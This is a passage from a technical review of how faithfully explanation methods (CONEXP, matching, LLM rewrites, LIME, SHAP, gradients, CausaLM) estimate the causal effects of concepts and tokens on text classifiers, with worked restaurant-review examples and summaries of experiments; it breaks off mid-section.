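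A less extreme confounder would provide such an argument. If C₀ agreed with the food in 90% of reviews, CONEXP for food would be 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.26, so food would still wrongly rank above service, at 0.2. Adjusting for C₀ would now give the correct 0.1, if someone had recorded C₀. But f and f′ would no longer give identical predictions, so the current proof depends on perfect agreement between C₀ and the food.

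Matching fits both of the theorem's categories. It uses an existing review as the stand-in, so the prediction for the stand-in is already among the observations, and the score is a function of observed data. Matching is therefore non-causal under a strict reading of the definition. But Gat and colleagues count matches as approximated counterfactuals and recommend matching as an alternative that needs fewer resources than rewriting texts.

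The theorem doesn't contradict itself here, because matches no longer meet the condition on errors once C₀ is present. A review with poor food and good service has C₀ = 0. Its match has good food, good service and C₀ = 1, and f′ gives it 0.7. The true counterfactual keeps C₀ = 0 and gets 0.5. The output is 0.2 too high for every match of a review with poor food and 0.2 too low for every match in the other direction. These errors raise the score for food from 0.1 back to 0.3. Whether a stand-in counts as an "approximated counterfactual" therefore depends on the model and the data-generating process, not on the technique alone.

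Part two applies to the non-causal class, which includes CONEXP, odds ratios, and anything else computed only from a fixed table of texts, labels and predictions. It doesn't apply to LIME or SHAP, which query the model on altered inputs, so their scores depend on predictions that the triplets don't contain. Gat and colleagues list both among intervention-based methods. It also doesn't apply to gradient methods or TCAV, which use slopes or internal representations as well as outputs.

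### The model's access to the hidden variable

In the restaurant graph, the classifier's prediction depends only on the text, but the construction adds an arrow from C₀ directly to the prediction. Gat and colleagues describe f′ as having "oracle access" to the concepts, and suggest in a footnote that in practice C₀ might control a modification of the text before it reaches the model.

The proof needs the extra arrow. If f′ could use only the text, it would agree with f on every text that ever occurs, so its causal effects could differ from f's only if an intervention produced texts that never occur otherwise. Nothing in the construction makes an intervention produce such texts, because C₀ leaves no trace in the text.

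However, a similar reversal is possible for an ordinary text classifier if the hidden variable does leave a trace. Suppose a classifier adds 0.1 when a review praises the dishes, 0.2 when it mentions the chef and 0.2 when it praises the service. Suppose also that the reviews that praise the dishes are exactly the ones that mention the chef. Two different processes could explain this:

| Why reviews mention the chef | Effect of better food | Effect of better service |
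|---|---|---|
| Diners who enjoy the food go on to mention the chef | 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Some restaurants have a famous chef, who cooks well and whom diners mention anyway | 0.1 | 0.2 |

In the second process, the famous chef is the hidden confounder. Improving the food without hiring the chef adds praise for the dishes but no mention of the chef. The reviews, labels, predictions and classifier are the same in both processes, but the order of the effects is reversed.

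This example is simpler than the one in the proof because it does not change the model. It is also less general, since it needs a text with two features that always occur together, while the theorem starts from any data-generating process.

The problem also affects methods that can run the classifier on any text. Such a method still has the same reviews, labels and classifier in both cases, so its expected scores are the same and it must get the order wrong in one of them. This is true even if it asks a language model to rewrite the reviews. A rewrite that improves the dishes without changing whether the chef is mentioned gives an effect of 0.1, and one that also adds a mention of the chef gives 0.3. Choosing between them requires knowing why diners mention chefs, which can't be learned from the reviews or the classifier.

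Part one avoids this difficulty by assuming stand-ins that are right for the process at work. Its phrase "every data-generating process" therefore refers to a different set of stand-ins for each process, not a single procedure that works for all of them.

Gat and colleagues accept part of this. They assume that the analyst knows the causal graph, and they restrict their methods to identifiable graphs, where the recorded variables are enough to determine the effect. They add that any method of causal estimation is restricted in the same way unless it makes further assumptions about the mechanism. But the graph in part two, with its hidden C₀, is not identifiable. The theorem therefore assumes good stand-ins for the counterfactual method, while the non-causal method is tested in a setting where no estimate from observed data could succeed.

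The earlier example, in which CONEXP ranked service above ambiance, is a better practical reason to distrust CONEXP than the theorem is. The example needed no hidden variable or specially built model, and adjustment corrected the order using the same data.

### Whether counterfactuals are required

In the abstract of the ICLR 2024 version of their paper, Gat and colleagues write that approximating counterfactuals "is required" for faithful explanations. The theorem shows only that approximated counterfactuals are enough and that no non-causal method is order-faithful in every case. A non-causal method can still be order-faithful in a particular case.

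Suppose researchers generate the reviews themselves and assign the food and the service independently at random. CONEXP then equals the causal effect of each concept, so it ranks the concepts correctly without any counterfactual texts. Part two still applies, in that a modified process with a hidden C₀ would produce the same data. But the researchers can rule that process out because they know they assigned the food at random.

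Part two shows that at least one reversal exists near any starting point, not how often reversals happen. "Near" here means one added variable, two added arrows and a different model. The added variable has to determine the concept completely, and the model has to respond to the variable and the concept in exactly opposite ways. Real classifiers are unlikely to be built like this. Experiments are needed to measure how often confounding changes a ranking in practice.

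Part two shows that the amount of data, the quality of the fit and the sophistication of the function cannot guarantee that a ranking is causal, because all three would be the same if the order were reversed.

### Whether real errors average to zero

Part one holds only if the errors cancel across the collection, though they needn't cancel for each review. Random errors, even large ones, don't bias the expected score, but systematic errors do, and there are several reasons to expect them.

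A language model editing a text may change more than the intended concept. *LLMs for Generating and Evaluating Counterfactuals*, which tests edits meant to flip a label, finds that the models write fluent texts but struggle to keep their changes minimal. Unneeded changes to style might raise predictions as often as they lower them. But a model asked to make the waiter friendly might well make the whole review warmer, which would raise nearly all the predictions.

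Suppose rewrites overstate the effect of service by 0.15 on average and the effect of food by 0.02. If the true effects are 0.2 and 0.3, the expected scores are 0.35 and 0.32, so service is wrongly ranked above food. If the rewrites overstated both effects by 0.15, or doubled both, the order would still be correct. Errors that average zero are therefore sufficient for order-faithfulness but not necessary, because it is enough that the errors don't differ too much between the concepts.

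Mediators cause another systematic error. Gat and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rewrite a description of a patient's symptoms to make the cough weaker, and told it that a cough can affect a sore throat. One of the two rewrites they print left the sore throat unchanged, and the other made it milder. Either rewrite may be reasonable for a single patient, but the total effect depends on how often each outcome would occur.

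Suppose a milder sore throat lowers the predicted probability of a disease by 0.4, and a weaker cough would actually ease the sore throat in 30% of patients. If the language model eases it in 50% of its rewrites, the estimated effect of the cough is off by (0.5 − 0.3) × 0.4 = 0.08. Gat and colleagues acknowledge that language models may get such frequencies wrong, and suggest reweighting the rewrites. The weights would have to come from medical knowledge about coughs and throats.

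Producing more rewrites would not remove this systematic error. Gat and colleagues use their definition to explain why averaging several stand-ins per review improves every method they tested, but averaging reduces only random error.

Their results suggest that much of the error is not random noise of this kind. If ten rewrites of a review had independent errors, averaging them would cut the typical error by about two thirds. For ChatGPT with a few examples in its prompt, averaging reduced the error distance only from 0.30 to 0.28. Some of the remaining error comes from the reference texts, which averaging the rewrites can't improve. Errors shared by all ten rewrites of one review could also still cancel across reviews. With matching, adding stand-ins beyond a certain number made the estimates worse, as one would expect if the less similar matches have systematic errors.

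Checking the assumption directly is difficult for real reviews. Toker and colleagues point out that the human-written counterfactuals used as references only approximate effects nobody has observed. If the people who rewrote the reviews and the language model both made the text warmer than a real diner would have, comparing their versions would not reveal it. For their generated texts, Toker and colleagues specify the whole data-generating process, including the language model that writes the texts, and remove all randomness from its word choice. This makes the reference effect for each generated text exact, so one could check whether a method's errors average to zero.

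*TimeSAE* replaces the assumption of zero average error with a limit on the size of the error. Its method alters concepts inside an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input and reconstructs it, so the total error is the error in the counterfactual prediction plus the error from imperfect reconstruction. The full proof, unlike the proof sketch, requires this total to be less than half the gap between the two true effects. This condition is stricter than part one in one way, because it limits the average absolute error and errors in opposite directions don't cancel. But it tolerates some systematic error, which part one does not.

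*TimeSAE* includes experiments on an artificial dataset whose generating factors are known, so the true effects of 200 interventions can be computed. The total error was 0.066, which meets the condition because it is below half the gap, 0.142. The rank correlation between true and estimated effects was 0.94. If every pair of interventions had met the condition, the correlation would have been 1, so some pairs must have had much smaller gaps than the one reported. *TimeSAE* reports no gap for data unlike the training data, because the true effects are unknown. Anyone who wants to apply the condition to a real classifier has the same difficulty, since calculating the gap requires knowing the two effects that the explanation is supposed to rank.

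## Whether word-level scores are causal because they perturb the input

LIME, SHAP and erasure methods run the model they explain on altered texts, so the second part of Gat and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover them. Their scores are causal in the sense that they depend on how the model responds to changes in its input. But these methods change tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads, rather than concepts such as the quality of the service.

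### Token interventions and concept interventions

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) distinguishes a feature of the world from the value fed into the algorithm. The two normally agree, but an analyst can change the input value without changing the feature itself. To find the effect of an input value on the output, the analyst needs to know only that the inputs cause the output, not how the features affect each other in the world.

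A text classifier's inputs are tokens. Deleting "rude" from the lobster review leaves "Excellent lobster and decor, but waiter." If the predicted rating rises from 3.6 to 4.3, deleting that token from that text has an effect of +0.7, which can be established without a causal graph.

The effect of deleting a complaint differs from the effect of better service, which was +1.1 in the earlier example. Deletion leaves a gap where the complaint was, whereas a diner who had met a friendly waiter would have written something else. The two effects can differ much more when a review complains about the service more than once. Suppose a diner writes that the waiter sighed, forgot the wine and brought the wrong bill, and the classifier lowers its rating by one star if a review contains at least one such complaint. Deleting any one of the three changes nothing, so erasure gives all these words a score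 of zero. Better service would have removed all three complaints and raised the rating by a star.

Adding up word scores doesn't solve this, because if three words each score zero, their sum is also zero. A deletion can also change a concept in an unintended direction. Deleting "not" from "not bad" leaves a complaint, so the score for "not" measures the effect of reversing the opinion rather than removing it.

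### Which texts each method queries

**Erasure** removes one token at a time. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, give the score of token i as

f(x) − f(x without token i).

A text of n tokens needs n + 1 queries, and every altered text is complete except for one token.

LIME removes random subsets of tokens before it fits its linear model, so many of the altered texts are missing a large share of their words. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) tried 100, 1,000 and 3,000 altered versions of each text in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*

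**KernelSHAP**, the version of SHAP that works for any model, also fits a linear model, but it gives a text that keeps k of n tokens the weight

(n − 1) / [C(n, k) × k × (n − k)],

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k tokens out of n. With these weights, and with the full and empty texts fitted exactly, the coefficients are the Shapley values. For the seven words of the lobster review, a text with one word or six gets a weight of 0.143, and a text with three or four gets 0.014. Nearly empty texts therefore matter as much as nearly complete ones. The number of subsets doubles with each extra token, so in practice the method samples them.

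**Integrated gradients** computes slopes mostly at points that lie between the numerical representations of real words and correspond to no text at all.

The earlier example with "excellent" and "rude" shows how much the choice of queries matters. The model returned 3.0 with neither word present, 4.4 with only "excellent", 2.0 with only "rude" and 3.2 with both.

| Method | "excellent" | "rude" |
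|---|---|---|
| Erasure | +1.2 | −1.2 |
| LIME (plain weighted regression) | +1.2 to +1.3 | −1.2 to −1.1 |
| Shapley value | +1.3 | −1.1 |

LIME's result depends on how little weight it gives to the empty text. All three methods summarise the same model correctly, but erasure gives the two words scores of equal absolute value, while the Shapley value ranks "excellent" first. The phrase "the effect of a word" is therefore incomplete unless we specify which other words are present when it is removed.

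### What replaces a removed feature

Many models can't leave an input blank. A credit model expects a number for income, so an explanation method that "removes" the income has to supply another one. It can use a fixed reference value or average the output over many possible values. If T is the set of features that keep their actual values, the two main ways of averaging are

- marginal: v(T) = E[f(x_T, X_rest)]
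- conditional: v(T) = E[f(x_T, X_rest) | X_T = x_T].

The marginal version of SHAP draws the missing values from the whole dataset, while the conditional version draws them only from cases that share the known values. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional expectations, then assumed that features were independent and computed marginal expectations because they were easier to compute. Other researchers tried to approximate the conditional expectations more closely. Janzing and colleagues argue that this would make SHAP worse, because the marginal expectation is the right quantity. It equals the average output under an intervention on the inputs, E[output | do(X_T = x_T)].

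Their simplest example has two binary features, and the second is an exact copy of the first. Both are 1 in half of all cases and 0 in the other half. The model is f = x₁ and ignores x₂. At the input (1, 1), the averages are:

| Features kept | Conditional | Marginal |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 1 | 0.5 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

With conditional expectations, either feature adds 0.5 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so each gets a Shapley value of 0.25. With marginal expectations, x₁ adds 0.5 in both orders and x₂ adds nothing, so x₁ gets 0.5 and x₂ gets 0.

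The conditional values measure how informative each feature is about the output, and x₂ alone is enough to predict f perfectly. Overwriting x₂, however, does not change the output. Only the marginal values are faithful in the causal sense, because they measure what would happen if a feature's input were overwritten.

Two other models, x₂ and (x₁ + x₂)/2, give the same outputs as x₁ on every input that occurs.

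| Model | Conditional values | Marginal values |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.5, 0 |
| x₂ | 0.25, 0.25 | 0, 0.5 |
| (x₁ + x₂)/2 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |

Conditional expectations involve only inputs that occur, so one could calculate them, like CONEXP, from a large enough table of inputs and outputs. A method can query the model thousands of times and still produce a correlational score if it replaces each removed feature with whatever usually accompanies the remaining ones.

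**Causal Shapley values** are a third option. Calculating them involves intervening on features in the world and letting the effects reach other features before the model receives them. The result depends on why the features agree. If x₁ causes x₂, or a third variable causes both, setting x₂ leaves x₁ unchanged and the values are again 0.5 and 0. If x₂ causes x₁, setting x₂ to 1 also sets x₁ to 1, and each feature gets 0.25, because x₂ has no direct effect on the output but affects it through x₁. Someone deciding what to change in the world may want this version, but it requires a causal graph, which the marginal version doesn't.

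Janzing and colleagues also ran simulations with linear models, in which they defined a feature's correct contribution as its coefficient times its distance from the average. Shapley values with marginal expectations came closer to this standard than those with conditional expectations, especially for features with a coefficient of zero. But in a linear model this standard is the marginal Shapley value, so the simulations show how the two versions differ but can't be used to determine which is right. That choice has to be based on the argument about interventions, which is convincing if the aim is to describe the model.

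In text, the closest equivalent to conditional removal is replacing a word with words a language model predicts from the context. If "rude" is removed from "The food was awful and the waiter was rude", most of the predicted words will be negative too, so substituting them barely changes the average prediction, even for a classifier that responds strongly to "rude". Drawing words from other reviews regardless of context avoids this, but produces sentences such as "the waiter was parking".

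### Inputs unlike the training data

The copied-feature example also shows a drawback of marginal removal. The three models differ only on the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), which never occur. All three fit the training data perfectly, so the data can't determine what a model does on those inputs. The marginal values describe a real property of the model, but that property may be an accident of training.

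Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) develop this objection for text in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. Critics had already complained that when deleting features lowers a model's performance, one can't tell whether the missing information or the unfamiliar input caused the drop. Hase and colleagues reply that the two needn't be separated for a single trained model, because replacing the features did change the prediction. Their own objection is that readers expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from data. Suppose a classifier learns the sentiment of single words, and an explanation replaces each word with the special mask token. The mask token never appeared in that training, so the classifier's output for it depends largely on the starting weights and training settings, and every score includes this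 arbitrary output.

To compare replacements, Hase and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa, with ten random seeds each, on a dataset of sentence pairs and a dataset of short extracts from film reviews. They removed the same random 20%, 50% or 80% of tokens in five ways and measured how far accuracy fell. It fell least when they used the mask token or hid tokens from the network's attention. For BERT on film reviews, replacing tokens with zeros lowered accuracy by up to 10.5 points more than using the mask token. Averaging over words that a language model proposed was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method. That last result suggests a weakness in the measure, because proposed words look natural but can carry false information about the label, so a fall in accuracy needn't mean that the input was unfamiliar.

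Their remedy was to add to each training batch a copy of every text with 50% to 95% of its tokens removed. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets, but it made the models up to 22.9 points more accurate on incomplete texts and nearly erased the differences between replacements. It also changed the results of faithfulness tests. On a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, the researchers searched at random for the tokens whose removal most reduced the model's confidence. The reduction was 56 points for ordinary models and 32 for the retrained ones. Much of the apparent success of explanations on ordinary models may therefore come from how those models react to incomplete text. Because retraining produces a different model, the remedy can't help someone explain a model already in use.

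Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh instead kept the model unchanged and made the altered texts fluent. They studied autoregressive language models, which are trained to predict the next token and, unlike BERT, aren't trained on masked text. An importance method picks the top 10% of tokens in a text, and a second language model, the editor, rewrites those tokens to try to change the prediction. If the prediction doesn't change, the share of tokens to rewrite rises by 10 percentage points at a time, up to 50%. An importance method does well if the editor needs to change few tokens.

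The researchers counted an altered text as unfamiliar if the explained model assigned it a lower probability than 99% of 200 original texts. The table gives the share of altered film reviews that were unfamiliar, with tokens chosen by gradient size. One version of Gemma-2b was fine-tuned for the task, and the other was a general instruction-following version.

| Replacement | Fine-tuned | Instruction-following |
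|---|---|---|
| Three editor models | 0.4–1.1% | 1.4–8.3% |
| Deletion | 0.3% | 19.9% |
| Hiding from attention | 0.1% | 80.9% |
| Mask token | 0.0% | 94.8% |
| Unknown-word token | 0.6% | 97.5% |

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh conclude that corrupted inputs remain familiar to the fine-tuned model. But the model's probabilities may no longer distinguish odd text from ordinary text. The test is constructed so that about 1% of the original reviews would count as unfamiliar, yet none of the texts full of mask tokens did. The figures for the instruction-following model are better evidence, and they favour fluent edits.

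Simple methods did best in the main test. For the fine-tuned model on film reviews, the smallest editor had to change 33.5% of tokens when they were chosen by gradient size, 35.5% when chosen by erasure, and 44.6% when chosen at random. KernelSHAP (44.1%) and integrated gradients (45.7%) were no better than chance, although integrated gradients used only five steps between reference and input. For the instruction-following model, no method consistently beat chance when the task was to classify news by topic.

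One way to avoid having to choose an artificial replacement is to study features that have natural substitutes. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, replaced actors' names in film reviews with other names of the same gender and the same number of tokens, so every altered text was still an ordinary review. Few other words in a review can be replaced without changing what it says.

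### Planted shortcuts

Whatever the replacement, one can test an importance method on a model whose most important tokens are known in advance. Bastings and colleagues planted shortcuts in three datasets: short film-review sentences, full film reviews, and comments labelled as toxic or not. They invented new tokens, inserted them into copies of real texts, and set the label by one of three rules:

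- **Single token:** one of two special tokens gives the label.
- **Token in context:** the special token gives the label only if another special token is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** the order of two special tokens gives the label, but neither token predicts it alone.

The added texts made each dataset 20% larger. Models trained on these larger datasets scored at least 99.7% on new texts whose labels followed the rule, so they must have used the planted tokens. Models trained on the original data scored 50% on the same texts.

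The researchers then checked how many of the top one or two places in each ranking went to the planted tokens. These are the results for short film-review sentences, for BERT and for an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text word by word:

| Method | BERT: single | BERT: context | BERT: order | LSTM: single | LSTM: context | LSTM: order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of gradient (L2) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
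| Gradient × input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Integrated gradients (mask or unknown-word reference) | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| LIME (3,000 texts, unknown-word token) | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

Gradient size was the best method for BERT, although it does not run the model on altered text. Perturbing the input is therefore not necessary for finding a shortcut, and does not guarantee finding one. For the LSTM, however, gradient size usually found only one token of each pair, so a result for one network is weak evidence about another.

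Details of the calculation mattered as much as the choice of method. Averaging the components of BERT's gradient instead of taking its length reduced the score on single tokens from 0.99 to about 0.4, presumably because positive and negative components cancel. LIME found 88% of the context tokens when it replaced words with the unknown-word token, but 62% when it used the mask token. Bastings and colleagues suggest that this is because BERT's fine-tuning data included the unknown-word token but not the mask token, which fits Hase and colleagues' argument. LIME also needs many queries to detect pairs. If each token had an even chance of removal, both members of a pair would remain in only a quarter of the altered texts. On full-length reviews, increasing the number of altered texts from 100 to 3,000 raised LIME's score for ordered pairs from 0.44 to 0.71.

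Eshuijs and colleagues used a less artificial shortcut. They inserted one actor's name into some positive reviews and another's into some negative ones, then trained GPT-2 to classify the reviews. Inserting names into 0.3% of the training reviews was enough to mislead the model. Replacing the original name in positive reviews with the one associated with negative reviews lowered accuracy from 84% to 54%. The opposite swap lowered accuracy on negative reviews from 70% to 33%.

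They then compared the importance scores of the planted name with those of a random name in the same reviews. LIME separated the two better than integrated gradients did. A new method, which reads the scores from inside the network, produced as little overlap between the two sets of scores as LIME and put them further apart. It also needed one run of the model instead of 3,000. The method finds the attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that push the output towards a label, then traces what they carry back to the tokens. Switching these heads off cut the average loss of accuracy from 30 points to 6, so the heads have a causal role. The comparison favours the new method, though, because the researchers designed it after studying how GPT-2 handles this shortcut.

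These experiments are the most favourable setting for word-level scores because the feature is just a planted token or name, so changing the token is the same intervention as changing the feature. No single token makes up a feature like the service in a restaurant review. The tests also check only whether a method ranks the right tokens at the top, not whether it orders weaker influences correctly.

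### Rankings that change when the model is retrained

The three models in the copied-feature example could come from three training runs on the same data. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear, meaning strongly correlated. They checked the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. They use the three terms as follows:

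- **Faithful:** the ranking puts one feature above another whenever the model's importance score for it is higher.
- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
- **Complete:** the ranking decides every pair, with no ties.

The proof assumes that for any two features in a correlated group, some trained model scores the first higher and another scores the second higher. A single ranking can't match both models. For example, the marginal values rank x₁ above x₂ for the model f = x₁ and below it for f = x₂.

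The theorem is correct, but as its terms are defined, faithfulness and stability conflict even without completeness. A tie between x₁ and x₂ is not faithful to either model, because each model's scores put them in a strict order. Completeness matters only under a weaker kind of faithfulness, in which a ranking may leave features unordered but must never reverse the order given by the model's scores.

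This sense of "faithful" also differs from faithfulness to causal effects, because it is judged by comparing a ranking with importance scores, whatever method produced them. A ranking by CONEXP would count as faithful to the CONEXP scores.

To see how common the problem is, Caraker and colleagues took 77 public datasets, nearly all of them tables of numbers and categories, and trained 20 boosted-tree models on each with different random seeds. They called a dataset unstable if at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 swapped SHAP order in more than 10% of the models. Of the 77 datasets, 71 had such correlated pairs and 52 (68%) were unstable. The unstable share was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for the rest.

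Caraker and colleagues call 68% a conservative lower bound, because a test with 20 models detects a pair with a true reversal rate of 10% only about a third of the time. But one pair is enough to make a dataset unstable, and large datasets have many pairs. A pair with a true rate of only 5% still crosses the threshold 7.5% of the time, so with 20 such independent pairs, the chance that at least one crosses it is 79%. The survey shows that reversals somewhere in the ranking are common, but it doesn't show that the top feature usually changes. Correlation alone doesn't produce reversals. In a set of 32,581 loans, three pairs of features were correlated but none was unstable, because one feature in each pair was clearly more important.

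The evidence for text is more limited. Caraker and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, with five random seeds and ranked the tokens of ten sentences by attention weight. The order of 14.5% of adjacent pairs was unstable, including the pair "not" and "bad". With only five models, a pair crosses the 10% threshold for instability if one model ranks it differently from the rest. Adding random noise to the attention weights instead made 88% of pairs unstable, but people don't obtain models that way. They call these results preliminary and note that attention weights are not SHAP values.

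They also trained 50 boosted-tree models on newsgroup posts, using word frequencies as features. The top-ranked word was unstable in 60% of posts. Yet only two pairs of words passed the 10% threshold in the overall ranking, and most words were nearly uncorrelated. Collinearity is therefore unlikely to explain most of the changes within single posts. Words with nearly equal scores could swap ranks after any small change to the model.

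Instability and misranking are separate faults. If one training run produces f = x₁ and another produces f = x₂, marginal Shapley values rank the features in opposite orders, but each ranking is correct for its model. A misranking is wrong about a single model, as when CONEXP put service above ambiance. It may also persist across training runs, because retraining doesn't change the correlations in the data. Conditional Shapley values give x₁ and x₂ 0.25 each for all three models. These scores are stable, but they don't show that one of the models ignores x₂.

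As a remedy, Caraker and colleagues propose averaging the SHAP values of about 25 retrained models. The average describes what the training procedure tends to produce, which is what a scientist looking for reproducible predictors needs, but it can be wrong about the model in use. In their simulation of loan decisions, the main reason for refusal differed between models for 43% of rejected applicants, and averaging gave everyone a stable reason. But each applicant was refused by one particular model. If that model relied on salary and ignored bonuses, an average that ranks the two equally gives the applicant a reproducible but incorrect explanation of the refusal.

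## How a counterfactual text is approximated

To measure how better service would change a model's prediction, researchers need the review that the same diner would have written about a friendly waiter. They never observe that review, so they need a substitute. They can write a new text, find an existing one, alter the numbers inside the network, or train a second network to predict the output the first would have given for the missing review. Each method needs different assumptions for its errors to average zero.

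### Asking a language model to rewrite the text

Gat and colleagues base the prompt on the causal graph, using it to tell a language model which concept to change and which confounders to keep fixed. An analyst who wants the total effect does not ask the model to fix the mediators, and can add that they may change too.

In their example of the cough and the sore throat, a patient writes to an online doctor, and a classifier suggests possible diseases. The sore throat is a mediator. The patient also reports a loss of taste, which is a confounder because one disease causes both it and the cough. GPT-4 wrote two texts for each of two prompts:

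| | Prompt for the direct effect | Prompt for the total effect |
|---|---|---|
| Change | weaker cough | weaker cough |
| Keep fixed | loss of taste, sore throat | loss of taste |
| May also change | nothing | sore throat |
| Sore throat in the rewrites | same wording as the original in both | painful "though not severely so" in one, "a slight soreness" in the other |

Gat and colleagues describe the first total-effect rewrite as ignoring the throat, although it tones the pain down a little. It also replaces "Another strange thing" with "What's more peculiar", a change unrelated to coughing. If that change affects the classifier's output, the cough's estimated effect will include it.

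The errors average zero if the language model changes what the concept would have changed, equally often, and makes no other edits that push predictions in one direction. Unwanted warmth, wrong frequencies for mediators and stereotypes can all violate this condition. When Gat and colleagues asked GPT-4 to make a tweet about feminism sound like a teenage girl's, the result began "OMG, like, I totally need feminism cuz". When also asked to make the writer a farmer, GPT-4 placed the events "out in the fields". Real farmers often tweet without mentioning fields, so a classifier's response to such edits may overstate the effect of the writer's job.

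The rewriting model doesn't have to be large. Gat and colleagues got the lowest errors with T5-base, a small model. They had to train it on a collection of reviews paired with human-written edits, though, while ChatGPT needed at most three example edits per concept.

### Finding a real text that matches

Matching replaces the missing review with one that somebody actually wrote. The simplest version is exact matching on predicted concepts. To estimate the effect of good service on a review that complains about it, the analyst

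1. uses three classifiers to predict the review's labels for food, ambiance and noise,
2. selects the reviews with good service and the same three labels,
3. draws one of them at random, and
4. subtracts the explained model's output for the original from its output for the match.

The errors average out to zero over a collection if the labels are correct and cover every confounder, style is unrelated to service, and every review has a match. The last condition often fails. Four concepts with three values each give 81 combinations, and Gat and colleagues had only about 730 candidate reviews, so some reviews may have no exact match.

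Matching has one advantage over rewriting when there are mediators. If the analyst matches patients on loss of taste but not on sore throat, the matched patients with weak coughs will have sore throats as often as such patients really do, whereas a language model has to estimate that frequency. This advantage applies only to the average effect, because a particular patient's sore throat may have had another cause and would have remained even with a weak cough.

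Averaging several matches reduces the error from differences in style but can't eliminate it. Suppose style makes the outputs for reviews with the same labels vary with a standard deviation of 0.2. A single random match then has a typical error of √(0.2² + 0.2²) = 0.28, because both the match and the original depart from the average style. Averaging ten matches lowers the error to √(0.2² + 0.2²/10) = 0.21. Adding more random matches can't lower it below 0.2, because their average still doesn't reproduce the original diner's style.

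Getting below that limit requires matches with a similar style. Gat and colleagues therefore train an encoder, a network that turns each text into a list of numbers called an embedding, so that good matches have similar embeddings. For "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter", with service changed to positive, the training uses four sets of texts. The encoder should rank them in this order of similarity to the original:

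| Set | Example |
|---|---|
| Counterfactuals written by ChatGPT | the same review with a friendly waiter |
| Valid matches | "A cozy atmosphere with great pizza and service" |
| Edits of the wrong concept | "Excellent lobster and rude waiter" |
| Invalid matches | "Too expensive for a loud chaos with bland food" |

Edits of the wrong concept rank above invalid matches because they at least share the original's style. The training minimises a contrastive loss, which is small when the original x is closer to the texts in a preferred set P than to those in another set N:

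loss(x, P, N) = −log [ Σ_P exp(s/τ) / (Σ_P exp(s/τ) + Σ_N exp(s/τ)) ].

Here s is the cosine similarity between the embedding of x and that of each text in the set, and τ = 0.1 controls how sharply the loss responds to differences in similarity. If x has a similarity of 0.9 to a preferred text and 0.7 to another, the loss is 0.13. If both similarities are 0.9, the loss rises to 0.69. Gat and colleagues add six such terms, which together compare every pair of sets.

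ChatGPT's edits also need checking. Gat and colleagues used concept classifiers to discard counterfactuals in which a confounder had changed. This filter made no difference with the original candidates. But when the researchers added reviews with the wrong concept edited, the encoder ranked these above valid matches unless the filter was used.

The quality of the matches depends heavily on the candidates. When Gat and colleagues added the human-written counterfactuals to the candidates, the average error distance fell from 0.52 to 0.09. Without these additions, the error in explaining one classifier was lowest with around 20 matches, and with about 100 it was as high as with a single match.

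Once the encoder is trained, matching no longer needs a language model. Gat and colleagues measured these times in 2023, with one match or rewrite per review:

| | One review | 100 reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Matching with the learned embedding | 0.03 s | 0.27 s |
| Exact matching on predicted concepts | 0.86 s | 1.95 s |
| Rewriting with T5-base | 0.84 s | 84 s |
| Rewriting with ChatGPT, no examples | 2.45 s | 245 s |

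The paper describes its matching method as 1,000 times faster than rewriting. In its table, matching is about 900 times faster than rewriting with ChatGPT and about 300 times faster than rewriting with T5-base. Rewriting 100 reviews took 100 times as long as rewriting one, which suggests that the rewrites ran one after another while the encoder processed its texts together. Running the rewrites in parallel would shorten the wait but not reduce the computation. Finding extra matches for a review adds no measurable time, whereas ten ChatGPT rewrites of one review took 2.95 seconds.

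### Changing the representation instead of the text

In 2021, Feder and colleagues considered it intractable in most cases to generate a text that differed in only one concept. Their method, CausaLM, alters the text's representation instead. It continues BERT's training on its two original tasks, predicting hidden words and judging whether one sentence follows another, and adds two small classifiers. One predicts the treated concept, whose effect the analyst wants. The other predicts a control concept, a possible confounder that the representation should keep. The total loss is

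L = L(words) + L(sentences) + L(control) − λ × L(treated).

Training adjusts both added classifiers to be as accurate as possible. But because of the minus sign, it adjusts BERT itself to help the control classifier and hinder the one for the treated concept, and λ sets how strongly it does so. If this adversarial training succeeds, the new representation contains the control concept but not the treated one.

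The effect is the average difference between the predictions of two classifiers, one using the ordinary BERT and one using the altered version. For each text, Feder and colleagues add up the absolute differences across classes. If the probabilities change from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.1, 0.4), the difference for that text is 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.6. Two separately trained classifiers would differ somewhat even if the concept had no effect, and because absolute differences can't cancel out, the estimate would still be above zero.

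Testing the method required texts with known counterfactuals. For gender and race, Feder and colleagues generated 33,738 sentences from 42 templates, each labelled with anger, sadness, fear or joy. "Sara feels excited as she walks to the gym" became a sentence about Dan when gender changed, and about Nia when race changed. Race was the control when gender was the treated concept, and vice versa. For adjectives, they deleted every adjective from a review, so "It's a lovely table" became "It's a table", and used the other parts of speech as controls. They had no known counterfactuals for a fourth concept, the topic of a review.

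They also varied the correlation between each concept and the label:

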